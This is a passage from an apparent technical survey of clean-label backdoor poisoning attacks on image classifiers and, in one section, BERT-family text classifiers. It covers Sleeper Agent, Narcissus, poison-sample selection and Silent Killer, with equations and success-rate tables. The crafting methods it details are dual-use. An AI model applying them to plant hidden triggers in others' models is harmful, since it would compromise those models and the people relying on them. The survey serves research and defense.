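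Souri and colleagues also applied random crops and flips to the poisons while crafting them, a technique they kept from the single-image attack. Geiping and colleagues had found it crucial. Without it, their attack succeeded 100% of the time on victims that trained on unmodified images but 32.5% of the time on victims that trained with crops and flips. With it, the success rate on victims that used crops and flips was 91.25%.

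To check the mechanism, Souri and colleagues plotted the cosine between the attacker's gradient and the poisons' gradient over the victim's training. They compared a clean model, a victim of the basic attack (33.95% average success) and a victim of the full attack (85.27%). Alignment was far better under the full attack, as the theory predicts. This is more direct evidence than a success rate because it comes from the victim and not from the surrogate. However, the plot covers only ResNet-18 victims of poisons made on ResNet-18. Souri and colleagues do not give a similar plot for a VGG victim, which would show whether weaker transfer goes with weaker alignment.

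Two further experiments fit the idea that the poisons act through gradients rather than by resembling the trigger. Souri and colleagues first replaced the usual patch with a different random patch in each run. The attack still succeeded 82.05% of the time, so the choice of pattern matters little. (Later attacks optimize the trigger as well.) They then drew the poisons from all ten classes, keeping the correct labels. The attack succeeded 41.90% of the time with 1% of the training set poisoned and 66.51% with 3%, so correctly labeled images from classes other than the source and target can evidently help to plant the backdoor.

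### Transfer to another architecture

Souri and colleagues ran their black-box tests on CIFAR-10 with the same 1% poison rate and 16/255 bound. The table adds the gray-box result for ResNet-18 from their main experiment:

| Surrogates | Rounds of retraining | ResNet-18 victim | MobileNet-V2 victim | VGG11 victim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ResNet-18 | 4 | 85.27% (gray-box) | 29.10% | 31.96% |
| Two MobileNet-V2, two ResNet-34 | 0 | 70.30% | – | 46.48% |
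| Four, none with the victim's architecture | 0 | 63.11% | 42.40% | 55.28% |
| Six, some with the victim's architecture | 0 | 68.46% | 67.28% | 85.37% |

Poisons made with a single ResNet-18 lose almost two thirds of their effect on the other two networks. Mixed ensembles do better on both, even when they exclude the victim's architecture. But Souri and colleagues retrained only the single surrogate, so the first row differs from the others in retraining as well as in the choice of surrogate. Retraining may have made the poisons more specific to ResNet-18, in which case poisons made without it would score above 30% on the other networks. Or retraining may help on every victim, in which case retrained ensembles would have scored higher than the table shows.

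The comparison is cleaner for ResNet-18 victims because the earlier ensemble of four ResNet-18s also had no retraining. That ensemble reached 74.81%, compared with 70.30% for four surrogates drawn from MobileNet-V2 and ResNet-34, and 63.11% for four drawn from MobileNet-V2 and VGG11. With the number of surrogates and the retraining held equal, excluding the victim's architecture lowered the result by about 12 points at most, and the standard error on the 74.81% was about 4 points. The much larger drop in the first row occurs when all the crafting relies on one network.

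The single-image attack gives similar evidence, with no retraining in any condition. Geiping and colleagues used the benchmark of Schwarzschild and colleagues, which has a tighter bound of 8/255:

| Surrogates | ResNet-18 victim | MobileNet-V2 victim | VGG11 victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ResNet-18 | 45% | 36% | 8% |
| Four ResNet-18 | 55% | 37% | 7% |
| Two each of ResNet-18, MobileNet-V2 and VGG11 | 49% | 38% | 35% |

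Adding more copies of ResNet-18 to the ensemble raised the success rate against ResNet-18 but had no effect against VGG11. Adding VGG11 raised the success rate against VGG11 more than fourfold. These results are for attacks on single images, not on triggered images in general, so only the pattern applies to Sleeper Agent, not the exact figures.

Transfer also depends on which architecture is the surrogate and which is the victim. When Souri and colleagues crafted poisons on VGG11 and attacked ResNet-18, the success rate was 57.47%, compared with 31.96% when they crafted on ResNet-18 and attacked VGG11. ResNet-18 is also somewhat easier to attack in the gray-box setting, with a success rate of 85% compared with 75% for VGG11, but that difference is too small to explain the whole asymmetry. A simple measure of distance between architectures can't explain it either, because the distance is the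 same in both directions.

He, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Sharpness-Aware Data Poisoning Attack*, repeated the test with poisons from ResNet-18 and found a similar drop, from 91.8% on ResNet-18 to 30.2% on MobileNetV2 and 31.9% on VGG11. They got 24.7% on a pretrained vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches. Another of their tables seems to conflict with these results. It gives 85.8% for VGG11 at the same bound and poison rate, although He and colleagues state that they made all their poisons on ResNet-18. This figure is close to what Souri and colleagues report for VGG11 in their comparison with earlier attacks, so He and colleagues may have used surrogates that matched the victims for that table.

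He and colleagues also proposed a remedy for overfitting to the surrogate. Before matching gradients, they shift the surrogate's weights a short distance in the direction that hurts the attack most, and then craft poisons that work even there:

$$\min_{\delta}\; \max_{\|v\|\le\rho}\; \mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}(\theta^*+v).$$

Here θ* denotes the weights trained on the poisoned data, and ρ limits the shift *v*. The method raised attack success to 97.1% on ResNet-18, 37.6% on MobileNetV2, 37.4% on VGG11 and 26.3% on the transformer, but most of the gap between architectures remained. The search covers only nearby weights of the same network, so its modest effect suggests that overfitting to one exact set of weights is a small part of the problem. *Sharpness-Aware Poisoning* (2026) applies the same worst-case idea to recommender systems and also finds that poisons overfit to a single fixed surrogate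 there.

Changing how the victim trains mattered less than changing its architecture. The original Sleeper Agent's success rate against a ResNet-18 victim was 91.8% when He and colleagues trained the victim with plain gradient descent and 92.3% when they used the Adam optimizer. Blanking out a random square of each training image raised the rate to 97.8%. Training for flat minima, where small weight changes barely affect the loss, lowered it to 79.9%.

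### Larger datasets and uneven results

On ImageNet, with a perturbation bound of 16/255 and a 0.05% poison rate, Souri and colleagues reached attack success rates of 44% on ResNet-18 and 41% on MobileNetV2, using surrogates with the same architecture as the victim. The patch covered less than 2% of the image. On ResNet-18, success fell to 22% without surrogate retraining, and to 27% or 28% when they halved either the number of poisons or the perturbation bound.

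The 0.05% amounts to 500 images, or nearly two in five of the target class. On CIFAR-100, where a 1% poison rate covers the whole target class, He and colleagues report a 58.3% success rate. Sleeper Agent's poisons do not contain the visible patch, so the attack can poison an entire class without making the model depend on the patch to recognize that class.

The poisoned ImageNet models were 2 to 3 points less accurate than the clean ones, but the poisons may not be responsible for the difference. The clean ResNet-18 and MobileNetV2 appear to be publicly available pretrained models, whereas the team trained the poisoned models with its own training schedule.

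Attack success varies widely between class pairs around all these averages. In the experiment with random patches, the standard error over 24 runs was 5.80 points, which implies a standard deviation of about 28 points. Souri and colleagues say that most trials of the full CIFAR-10 attack exceeded 95%, so a minority must have done badly to bring the average down to 85%. They suggest that some classes contain large objects that dominate the picture even with the patch on it. An attacker who cares about one particular pair of classes cannot infer much from the average.

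### Lower figures in recent comparisons

In a 2026 comparison, Yang and colleagues ran Sleeper Agent on CIFAR-10 with 500 poisons and its published settings, and obtained 61.3%. Their main experiments use one class pair, with automobiles as the source and airplanes as the target. If they used only that pair here too, their result does not contradict the original average, because it is less than one standard deviation below it.

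Their main comparison uses much smaller budgets, and there Sleeper Agent mostly fails:

| Dataset | Poisons | Bound | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 20 | 10/255 | 0.70% |
| CIFAR-100 | 50 | 10/255 | 1.00% |
| CelebA-8 | 20 | 10/255 | 36.10% |
| ImageNet, 100 classes | 520 | 16/255 | 0.00% |

The CIFAR-10 result is unsurprising, since the original tests gave only 25% with 50 poisons at 16/255 and 56% with 500 poisons at 10/255. The zero on ImageNet is harder to explain, because the bound and the poisoned share of the target class are about the same as in the experiment that gave 44%. One unlucky class pair could account for it, or the trigger may have been weaker. Yang and colleagues repeat each test, including the one of Sleeper Agent, with the trigger amplified by half. This suggests that they limited the patch to the perturbation bound, whereas the original patch is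 fully visible.

The 36.10% on CelebA-8 may overstate the backdoor's effect. The classes are combinations of three facial attributes, and the source and target classes differ only in whether the person is smiling. The clean model misclassifies about a fifth of all faces, so it would probably assign some patched faces to the target class even without poisoning. Yang and colleagues report how often this happens with their own pattern, but not with Sleeper Agent's patch.

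*Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* tested Sleeper Agent on very small datasets. With 100 images per class from CIFAR-10 and 20% of the target class poisoned, the attack succeeded 10.41% of the time. Its success rate was 5.56% on a ten-class ImageNet subset of the same size and below 2% on three datasets with more classes. These rates count triggered images generally, not only those from a single source class. A victim trained on a thousand images also learns much less overall, including about the trigger. Neither this comparison nor that of Yang and colleagues reports Sleeper Agent's success on a victim whose architecture differs from the surrogate's.

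### The cost of crafting

Gradient matching takes little compute when the surrogate isn't retrained. Geiping and colleagues used a pretrained surrogate to poison ImageNet for a single test image in under four GPU hours, and estimated that MetaPoison would need over 500 GPU days. Retraining the surrogate uses up part of that saving. On CIFAR-10, Sleeper Agent trains its surrogate for 40 epochs at the start and another 40 in each of four rounds, for a total of 200. On ImageNet, each of the two rounds takes 80 epochs over more than a million images.

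In tests by He and colleagues on CIFAR-10, their version of Sleeper Agent took 4,031 seconds, a little over an hour, while the single-image attack, which does no retraining, took 157 seconds. The time grew almost in proportion to the number of surrogates, reaching 8.6 hours with eight, but gray-box success rose only from 97.1% to 100%. Yang and colleagues found that most surrogate-based attacks, including Sleeper Agent, took between 1,000 and 100,000 seconds on one graphics card.

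Crafting also requires a lot of data. The attacker needs source-class images to compute the gradient that the poisons are built to match, and Souri and colleagues trained and retrained their surrogates on the same dataset the victim would use. In their black-box tests, the attacker therefore doesn't know the victim's architecture or weights but does have its training data.

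## Optimizing a trigger with only target-class and out-of-distribution data

Narcissus requires much less of the victim's training data than Sleeper Agent does. Zeng and colleagues assume an attacker who has example images of the target class, knows roughly what the victim's model is for, and can collect related images elsewhere. In face recognition, for example, the attacker could download photographs of strangers. Zeng and colleagues mention only the target-class examples in the abstract of their 2022 preprint, but they mention both target-class samples and public out-of-distribution data in the abstract of the version published in November 2023.

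Narcissus also optimizes the trigger itself. The three attacks described so far start from an arbitrary pattern, which Zeng and colleagues say is why they need so many poisons. A random colored square has nothing to do with birds, so a model needs many examples to learn the association. Narcissus instead searches for a pattern that already tends to make a classifier predict "bird".

### The ideal objective

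Suppose first that the attacker somehow had the finished victim model *f* with its weights θ. Given a set *D*ₜ of images from the target class *t*, the ideal trigger would be

$$\delta^* = \arg\min_{\delta\in\Delta} \sum_{x \in D_t} \mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, t\big), \qquad \Delta = \{\delta : \|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon\}.$$

The same pattern δ goes onto every image, and the loss 𝓛 falls as the model becomes more confident that the image belongs to class *t*. The set Δ contains every pattern that changes no pixel value by more than ε.

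The optimization starts from bird images that the model already classifies correctly and makes the model more confident that they are birds. An attacker looking for a universal adversarial perturbation would normally start from trucks and ships and push them over the boundary into the bird class. Zeng and colleagues describe the trigger as pointing toward the inside of the class, and they credit this direction for the trigger's transfer between models.

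A linear classifier with two classes shows why a pattern computed on birds can also affect trucks. Let the model compute a score *s* = *w* · *x* + *b* and answer "bird" when *s* is positive, with the usual loss log(1 + e⁻ˢ) for a bird. The gradient of the loss with respect to the pattern is

$$\nabla_\delta \mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{1+e^{s}}\; w.$$

The fraction is the probability that the model still gives to "not a bird". It differs between images, but the direction *w* does not, so all the birds pull the pattern the same way. The best pattern within the bound sets each value to +ε or −ε, matching the sign of the corresponding weight, and it raises the score of any image whatever by

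$$w\cdot\delta^* = \varepsilon \sum_j |w_j|.$$

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values. If pixels run from 0 to 1, a bound of 16/255 is about 0.063, and with an average weight of 0.05 the score rises by about 9.6. A truck image with a score of −5 would then be confidently classified as a bird, although no single pixel has changed much. In a deep network the best direction varies from image to image, so summing over many bird images favors a pattern that raises the score on most of them.

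### Two stages of surrogate training

The victim model doesn't yet exist when the attacker computes the trigger, so Zeng and colleagues solve the same problem on a surrogate, which they train in two stages.

In the first stage, the surrogate learns to classify the out-of-distribution data. For an attack on CIFAR-10, this data is Tiny-ImageNet, which shares no classes with CIFAR-10. The surrogate learns features that are useful for most photographs, such as edges, textures and shapes. In the second stage, the attacker briefly fine-tunes it on images of the target class alone, in this case birds, for five passes in the main experiments. This teaches it features that characterize birds.

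Zeng and colleagues report similar attack performance when training on target-class and out-of-distribution data at once, but the attacker would then have to repeat the whole training for every new target class. With two stages, the attacker can reuse the long first stage for any target and repeat only the short second one.

The two datasets overlap somewhat in content. Tiny-ImageNet has no class named "bird", but it includes geese, albatrosses and king penguins, so a surrogate trained on it learns from many images of feathers and beaks under other labels.

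### Computing the trigger and inserting it

The pattern starts at zero everywhere. At each step, the attacker takes a batch of target-class images, adds the current pattern to all of them, averages the gradient of the loss with respect to the pattern, and moves the pattern a small distance in the direction that lowers the loss. The attacker then resets any value past the bound to the bound. The main experiments use 1,000 steps.

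This optimization is much simpler than the one in Sleeper Agent, which has to find a separate alteration for each poison. Here, the surrogate's weights stay fixed throughout, and the only unknown is a single pattern the size of one image.

The attacker then picks a few target-class images at random, adds the optimized trigger and leaves the labels unchanged. The poisoned images contain the trigger, as in the label-consistent attack, so the victim model can learn it directly. At test time the attacker multiplies the trigger by three before adding it, which raises the maximum change to 48/255. Zeng and colleagues justify this by saying that people check test inputs less closely than training data, often because the model has to answer in real time.

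### Results on three datasets

With 25 poisons, a bound of 16/255 and threefold amplification, the attack succeeded 97.36% of the time on CIFAR-10. Accuracy was 95.20% on clean images, compared with 95.59% for an unpoisoned model, and accuracy on clean birds did not fall at all. Zeng and colleagues gave three earlier attacks the same number of poisons, along with surrogates trained on every class of the victim's own dataset:

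| Dataset | Poisons | Out-of-distribution data for Narcissus | Narcissus | Label-consistent | Hidden Trigger | Sleeper Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 25 | Tiny-ImageNet | 97.36% | 3.21% | 4.87% | 6.00% |
| PubFig (faces) | 3 | CelebA | 99.89% | 0.15% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 50 | Caltech-256 | 85.81% | 1.72% | 2.51% | 4.00% |

The last two columns count images from one source class only, which is the easier test. These budgets are far below the ones for which the earlier attacks were designed, so the table shows that Narcissus needs fewer poisons, not that the others never work. (Dirty-label attacks are a harder comparison on CIFAR-10, where they came much closer to Narcissus.)

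On PubFig, a dataset of photographs of 83 public figures, the attack worked with only three altered images out of 12,454. Zeng and colleagues suggest two reasons. Face photographs resemble one another, so it may be easier to find a pattern that strongly indicates one person without clashing with features of the others. The images are also 224 pixels on a side instead of 32, so the optimization has more values to adjust. The second reason fits the linear example above, where the effect on the score grows with the number of values.

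Zeng and colleagues also computed a small square version of the trigger to show to a camera. They displayed it on a phone, and a model trained on Tiny-ImageNet with 50 poisoned images predicted "bullfrog" when the phone came into view. A white square and a square of random noise, each tested on its own poisoned model, did not have this effect. The researchers demonstrated this in a video and gave no success rate.

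In all these experiments, the attacker seems to have the whole target class available for computing the trigger, even though only a few of its images are poisoned. Someone who contributes only 25 bird photographs to a shared dataset would need to get the other bird images from elsewhere to compute the trigger the same way.

### What the target-class stage adds

To see how much each stage contributes, Zeng and colleagues varied the number of fine-tuning rounds on birds and the number of steps used to compute the trigger. All other settings stayed as in the main CIFAR-10 experiment, and each figure is an average of three runs:

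| Steps | No fine-tuning | 1 round | 5 rounds | 10 rounds | 15 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 70.63% | 90.60% | 77.17% | 79.37% | 90.51% |
| 300 | 75.32% | 91.52% | 90.13% | 87.83% | 88.48% |
| 500 | 81.63% | 95.36% | 96.04% | 87.67% | 89.10% |
| 1,000 | 85.88% | 90.61% | 97.36% | 85.74% | 83.80% |

A surrogate trained only on Tiny-ImageNet, with no fine-tuning on birds, still produced a trigger that worked 85.88% of the time, which is perhaps the most surprising result in the paper. The attacker did use bird images to compute the trigger, but the surrogate had never learned "bird" as a class, and Zeng and colleagues don't explain which of its outputs they used in place of that class. If the output belonged to an unrelated Tiny-ImageNet class, the trigger would have been a strong, easily learned pattern with no special connection to birds, which would weaken the idea that the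 trigger works because it represents the target class. The result would be much less surprising if the output belonged to one of the bird-like classes.

Five rounds of fine-tuning raised the rate to 97.36%, but ten rounds brought it back to 85.74%. Zeng and colleagues think that the surrogate overfits to the target-class images, so the loss is already tiny before trigger optimization begins and there is little left to improve. The same thing happens in the linear example, where a bird image with a score of 2 has a gradient factor of about 0.12 and one with a score of 8 has about 0.0003. A very confident surrogate therefore gives almost no signal about which pattern would help.

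The rest of the table fits this explanation less well. With only 150 steps, fifteen rounds of fine-tuning did better than five, and with fifteen rounds the trigger mostly got worse with more optimization steps. Some of this is probably noise, since there were only three runs. The 97.36% may also slightly overstate the method's success, because it is the highest of the twenty figures and comes from the setting used for the main results. An attacker with only target-class data could not have produced this table, because training the test victims requires the other nine classes.

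### Nine pairs of architectures

Zeng and colleagues tested transfer with ResNet-18, GoogLeNet and EfficientNet-B0, using each as surrogate and as victim. The poison rate was again 0.05% of CIFAR-10:

| Victim | ResNet-18 surrogate | GoogLeNet surrogate | EfficientNet-B0 surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 97.36% | 99.50% | 82.05% |
| GoogLeNet | 99.55% | 100.00% | 100.00% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 99.97% | 100.00% | 87.82% |

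The published table swaps the rows and columns used here and does not clearly label which are surrogates and which are victims. Its rows must be the surrogates, because the accompanying text describes GoogLeNet as the best surrogate for every victim, and the results match that description (with one tie) only if the table is read this way.

Using the same architecture for the surrogate and victim brought no visible advantage. Attack success averaged 95.1% across the three matched pairs and 96.8% across the six mismatched pairs. Sleeper Agent's success rate, by comparison, fell from 85% to about 30% when the victim's architecture differed from that of its single ResNet-18 surrogate. EfficientNet-B0 was a fairly poor surrogate even for its own architecture, and its weakest result was 82.05%, against ResNet-18.

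The choice of surrogate therefore mattered more than its similarity to the victim. Zeng and colleagues note that GoogLeNet was also the most accurate of the three networks under the same training, and suggest that a more accurate surrogate extracts better features of the target class. This explanation is plausible, but three architectures are too few to establish it.

The test is also limited to three convolutional networks, one dataset and one target class. Six of the nine figures are above 99%, so close to the maximum that they could hide real differences between pairs. A tighter bound or less amplification would have shown whether some of those pairs transfer better than others.

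### Other datasets and a transformer

A wider test comes from a paper about detecting and removing backdoors. Arazzi and Nocera (2026), in *LoRA as Oracle*, needed Narcissus victims on several datasets and found that the published CIFAR-10 trigger did not carry over to the others. They therefore computed new triggers for CIFAR-100 and for GTSRB, a set of German traffic signs. The surrogate was a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 plus the one target class. They allowed changes of up to 32/255, twice the original bound, and again tripled the trigger at test time:

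| Victim's dataset | ResNet-18 | VGG-19 | DenseNet | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 94.6% | 97.4% | 94.4% | 0.8% |
| GTSRB | 55% | 38% | 81% | 94% |

The 0.8% may be so low because the transformer had barely learned the task, classifying only 20% of clean CIFAR-100 images correctly. Arazzi and Nocera instead blame the change in architecture from a convolutional network to a transformer. But on GTSRB, where the transformer reached 81% accuracy, it was the most vulnerable of the four victims. The original CIFAR-10 trigger also worked nearly 100% of the time on all four networks.

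The results for the convolutional victims suggest that the data can matter more than the architecture. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain the same kind of small photographs, and a surrogate trained on one worked well for the other. Traffic signs look very different, and two of the three convolutional victims were much harder to attack on that data. Even the successful attacks needed a larger bound than the original 16/255, at which Arazzi and Nocera got only 23%. They also replaced the original loss because it gave a success rate of about 0.1% in their setup, where the surrogate already classified the target images confidently. The same saturation may explain why long fine-tuning hurts.

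These figures are hard to compare with the original ones because the number of poisons is unclear. The default poison rate of 20% cannot be a share of the whole training set, because a clean-label attack poisons only target-class images, which make up just 10% of CIFAR-10.

### Choosing which images to poison

Narcissus adds its trigger to randomly chosen bird images. Sleeper Agent gained about 30 points by using a surrogate to choose its images, but that surrogate was trained on every class. In *Wicked Oddities*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) asked whether an attacker who supplies only one class, and knows nothing about the other classes or the victim model, could also choose images well. With this approach, the trigger can be any fixed pattern, and the surrogate is used only to rank the images.

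As in Sleeper Agent, the best images to poison are those that are already hard to classify, such as a bird photographed from an odd angle or against an unusual background. Nguyen and colleagues first checked this with a model trained on all of CIFAR-10, ranking images by the error in its predicted probabilities. The same trigger worked better when the poisoned images were harder to classify.

Without the other classes, the attacker can't measure that error. The first substitute uses a pretrained network *g* that anyone can download. The attacker runs every target-class image through it, obtains a feature vector *z* = *g*(*x*) for each, and compares images by cosine distance:

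$$d(x_i,x_j) = 1-\frac{z_i\cdot z_j}{\|z_i\|\,\|z_j\|}, \qquad s(x)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} d(x,x_i).$$

The sum runs over the *k* nearest neighbors of *x* within the class. A typical airplane that has cosines of about 0.9 with its neighbors scores 0.1, and an unusual one with cosines of about 0.5 scores 0.5. The attacker poisons the images with the highest scores. This takes no training, and the attacker uses the pretrained network only to judge which images look alike. The score is a rough substitute for the error measured by the fully informed model, with which it had a correlation of 0.504 on one CIFAR-10 class.

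The second method uses out-of-distribution data, much as Narcissus does. The attacker adds the target class to a dataset such as Tiny-ImageNet, trains a surrogate on the combination, and poisons the target-class images with the highest loss. The outside data can either keep its own class labels or be merged into a single class, which is cut down to about the size of the target class so that it doesn't dominate the training. The surrogate learns to tell the target class from unrelated objects, and its mistakes indicate which target-class images are unusual.

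### The measured gain from selection

Nguyen and colleagues tried three fixed triggers on CIFAR-10: a small checkerboard patch, a faint overlay of a cartoon cat, and faint wavy stripes. The table gives success rates with 500 poisons, which is 10% of the target class:

| Victim | How the attacker chose the images | Patch | Overlay | Stripes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | At random | 45.01% | 37.55% | 60.54% |
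| | Distance, self-supervised network | 91.68% | 52.90% | 80.59% |
| | Distance, supervised network | 92.14% | 60.86% | 85.42% |
| | Loss, outside data in many classes | 81.27% | 56.89% | 80.76% |
| | Loss, outside data as one class | 80.75% | 57.29% | 79.07% |
| VGG19 | At random | 78.39% | 23.84% | 45.54% |
| | Distance, self-supervised network | 82.60% | 42.23% | 70.23% |
| | Distance, supervised network | 89.61% | 38.84% | 74.38% |
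| | Loss, outside data in many classes | 88.44% | 38.39% | 65.80% |
| | Loss, outside data as one class | 81.01% | 40.58% | 72.35% |

A self-supervised network learns from unlabeled images, while a supervised one learns from labeled images. Every method beat random choice on both victims. The distance methods used a ResNet-50 and the loss methods used a ResNet-18, so the VGG19 rows also test transfer. The supervised network added an average of about 32 points on ResNet-18 and 18 on VGG19 across the triggers.

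The choice of ranking network seems to matter little. With the striped trigger, six pretrained image networks gave success rates between 73% and 85%, all well above the 60.54% for random choice. CLIP, which learned to match images with captions, reached only 65.48% when the attacker ranked images by distance. Nguyen and colleagues suspect that matching captions makes it ignore fine visual detail. An earlier NeurIPS workshop paper, *Clean-label Backdoor Attacks by Selectively Poisoning with Limited Information from Target Class*, used self-supervised networks in this way and reported 91% for the striped trigger at a poisoning ratio of 10%.

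The number of neighbors made a modest difference, from 82.35% with 5 to 74.76% with 10,000. The class has only 5,000 images, so the same images should be used with 5,000 neighbors as with 10,000, yet the results differ by 2.6 points. Differences of that size elsewhere in these experiments may also be noise.

On traffic signs the gains were smaller and less reliable. With 10% of the target class poisoned and ResNet-18 as the victim, choosing samples by distance in the self-supervised network raised the striped trigger's success rate from 48.07% to 57.12%, and the patch's only from 5.80% to 10.91%. Nguyen and colleagues describe the improvements on this dataset as consistent, but their figures include exceptions. On VGG19, a surrogate trained on outside data in many classes did worse than random choice for both the overlay and the stripes, at every poison rate they tried. A surrogate trained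 to separate a speed-limit sign from animals and furniture may not identify which speed-limit signs are hard to tell from other signs.

Image selection also transferred to transformers. Nguyen and colleagues used a pretrained ResNet-50 to choose 500 images for a vision transformer trained on CIFAR-10, which raised the patch trigger's attack success rate from 11.26% to 47.20%. The overlay and stripe triggers gained 16 and 9 points. On a second transformer, trained on traffic signs, the overlay's success rate roughly doubled to 54.66%, while the patch's rose by less than a point.

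An attacker may have only part of the target class. Nguyen and colleagues tested an attacker who could see only a fifth of the class and poisoned 5% of the class. The striped trigger succeeded 68.92% of the time when the attacker selected which samples to poison, and 45.27% of the time without selection. Selecting from the whole class raised the success rate to 76.35%.

### Selection with and without the other classes

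Knowing the other classes should help the attacker find hard images, but the evidence for a large advantage is weak. Nguyen and colleagues compared their methods with a surrogate trained on all of CIFAR-10 that picks the images with the highest loss. That surrogate reached 87.62% with the patch, 58.20% with the overlay and 80.76% with the stripes, while they report 91.68%, 66.45% and 80.59% for their distance method. The 66.45% appears to be an error, because their main results give that figure for twice as many poisons and 52.90% for this poison rate. With that correction, the attacker with full data does better on the overlay, worse on the patch and about equally well on the stripes.

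Loss on a finished model is not the best use of full data, however. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *A Set of Generalized Components to Achieve Effective Poison-only Clean-label Backdoor Attacks*, compared several ways of ranking CIFAR-10 images with a surrogate that trains on all ten classes. A forgetting score counts how often the surrogate, during training, classifies an image correctly and later gets it wrong. Their own score also considers which wrong classes the image receives, and favors images that the surrogate confuses with a variety of classes. With 1% of the training set poisoned, the success rates were:

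| Ranking | Patch | Overlay | Reduced color levels in blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 37.24% | 53.41% | 1.37% |
| Loss | 52.71% | 59.43% | 28.02% |
| Forgetting | 71.74% | 71.05% | 74.39% |
| Forgetting and variety of errors (best version) | 82.13% | 84.88% | 82.54% |

The most striking result is in the last column, where the trigger slightly coarsens the blue channel and whether it worked at all depended on which 500 images carried it. Wu and colleagues tried four versions of their score, and the bottom row takes the best for each trigger, so it looks somewhat better than any single version would. An attacker with only target-class data could not compute the variety of errors in this form, because it depends on the victim's other classes.

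*Diversity Matters* (2026) also applies the idea to a dirty-label attack. The attacker uses a public encoder with frozen weights to choose which images from other classes to poison and relabel. This requires no information about the victim's architecture, but the attacker has the full training set.

### Selection combined with Narcissus

An optimized trigger and careful selection can work together. Nguyen and colleagues ran Narcissus on CIFAR-10 with 25 poisons chosen in three ways, and repeated the test on Tiny-ImageNet:

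| Images chosen | CIFAR-10 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 13.06% | 1.88% |
| Random | 56.16% | 90.40% |
| Hard | 89.65% | 95.78% |

Easy images almost disabled the attack on both datasets, so even a trigger optimized for the target class needs images in which it is useful to the model. Choosing images at random on CIFAR-10 gave 56.16%, far below the original 97.36% with the same number of poisons. Chance could account for part of the gap, since 25 random images might include several hard ones or almost none, but it is unlikely to explain all of it because both figures are averages of three runs.

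### Selecting texts with a surrogate

The same approach works on text, where the type of surrogate makes a clearer difference. In *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification*, Kirci and Gursoy (2025) trained a surrogate on the victim's whole training set and poisoned the target-class texts whose correct label it gave the lowest probability. A positive film review that the surrogate misclassifies as negative is a good candidate. The triggers were fixed: an inserted sentence such as "I watched this movie", a rare word, a biblical style, or a particular sentence structure. The poison rate was 2%.

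The default surrogate was BERT, a transformer language model. The victims were BERT, two related transformers (RoBERTa and DistilBERT), and an LSTM, an older type of network that reads text word by word. Selection raised the average success rate from 42.2% to 67.7% across 48 combinations of victim, dataset and trigger.

Part of that gain may come from failed training runs. In six of the 48 combinations, the victim model trained with randomly chosen poisons had an attack success rate of zero. Its clean accuracy was 49.9% on a two-class task in one case and exactly 86.0% in the other five, which is consistent with a model that gives the same answer to every text. Leaving out these six combinations reduces the average gain from 25.5 points to about 19.5.

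The gain also depended heavily on the victim model. The average success rate rose by 27 to 42 points for the three transformers, but by only 3 for the LSTM, from 58.1% to 61.3%. Apparently, the texts that are hard for BERT are not the ones that would make an LSTM rely on the trigger.

Kirci and Gursoy then varied the surrogate, using the inserted sentence as the trigger. On IMDB, a set of film reviews, the results for three of the victims were:

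| Surrogate | LSTM victim | BERT victim | RoBERTa victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (random choice) | 13.0% | 10.0% | 5.7% |
| LSTM | 15.7% | 44.0% | 5.0% |
| BERT | 16.0% | 62.0% | 90.3% |
| RoBERTa | 19.3% | 84.7% | 86.3% |
| DistilBERT | 21.3% | 72.3% | 91.0% |

Texts selected with one transformer worked well against the others, and BERT was easier to attack with texts selected using DistilBERT or RoBERTa than with those selected using BERT. Texts selected with the LSTM helped against BERT, though less than those selected with a transformer, and were no better than randomly selected texts against RoBERTa. On SST2, a set of short review sentences, the LSTM selections gave attack success rates of 98.0% against DistilBERT, 81.0% against BERT and 0% against RoBERTa. The 0% may reflect another failed training run, since random selection also gave 0% against RoBERTa on SST2, in the run with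 49.9% accuracy.

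## Optimizing the trigger and the poisons together

Sleeper Agent adjusts the poisons to suit an arbitrary trigger patch, while Narcissus optimizes the trigger and adds it to ordinary target-class images. An attacker can also optimize both the trigger and the poisons. *Silent Killer* (Lederer, Maimon and Rokach, 2023) optimizes the trigger first and then the poisons. COMBAT (2024) trains a network to produce triggers while training the surrogate on the resulting poisons.

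### A universal perturbation as the trigger

Silent Killer begins with a universal adversarial perturbation. The attacker trains a surrogate *F* on clean data, takes the images *D*ₛ of the source class, and looks for one pattern that makes the surrogate assign them to the target class *t*:

$$\delta^* = \arg\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\;\sum_{x\in D_s}\mathcal{L}\big(F(x+\delta),\,t\big).$$

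This is nearly the Narcissus objective, but the images come from the source class. The attacker therefore needs source-class images, and Lederer and colleagues assume access to the victim's whole training set. On CIFAR-10, they bound both the poisons and the trigger at 16/255 and do not amplify the trigger at test time.

An earlier dirty-label attack had used such perturbations as triggers and succeeded 96% to 100% of the time on CIFAR-10. Lederer and colleagues first tried a straightforward clean-label version, which adds the pattern to target-class images without changing their labels. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, they used a looser bound of 64/255 and poisoned 1% of the training set. The success rate averaged 78.72% over all 90 pairs of digits, but was only 24.65% for turning a 3 into a 1 and 26.53% for turning a 0 into a 4. They suspect that in such cases the victim model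 learns the digit's own shape so easily that it does not use the pattern.

The second stage is meant to prevent this, using gradient matching from Sleeper Agent. Each poison starts as a target-class image with the trigger already added. The attacker selects these images as in Sleeper Agent but does not retrain the surrogate. The trigger stays fixed during this stage, so it never adapts to the poisons. Lederer and colleagues leave joint optimization of the trigger and poisons to future work.

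### What each stage adds

To measure the second stage, Lederer and colleagues ran the attack with and without gradient matching. The CIFAR-10 figures are averages over 24 random class pairs with 500 poisons, and the surrogate and victim share an architecture:

| Victim | Perturbation alone | With gradient matching |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 82.43% | 90.65% |
| VGG11 | 96.30% | 98.51% |
| MobileNetV2 | 94.11% | 98.52% |
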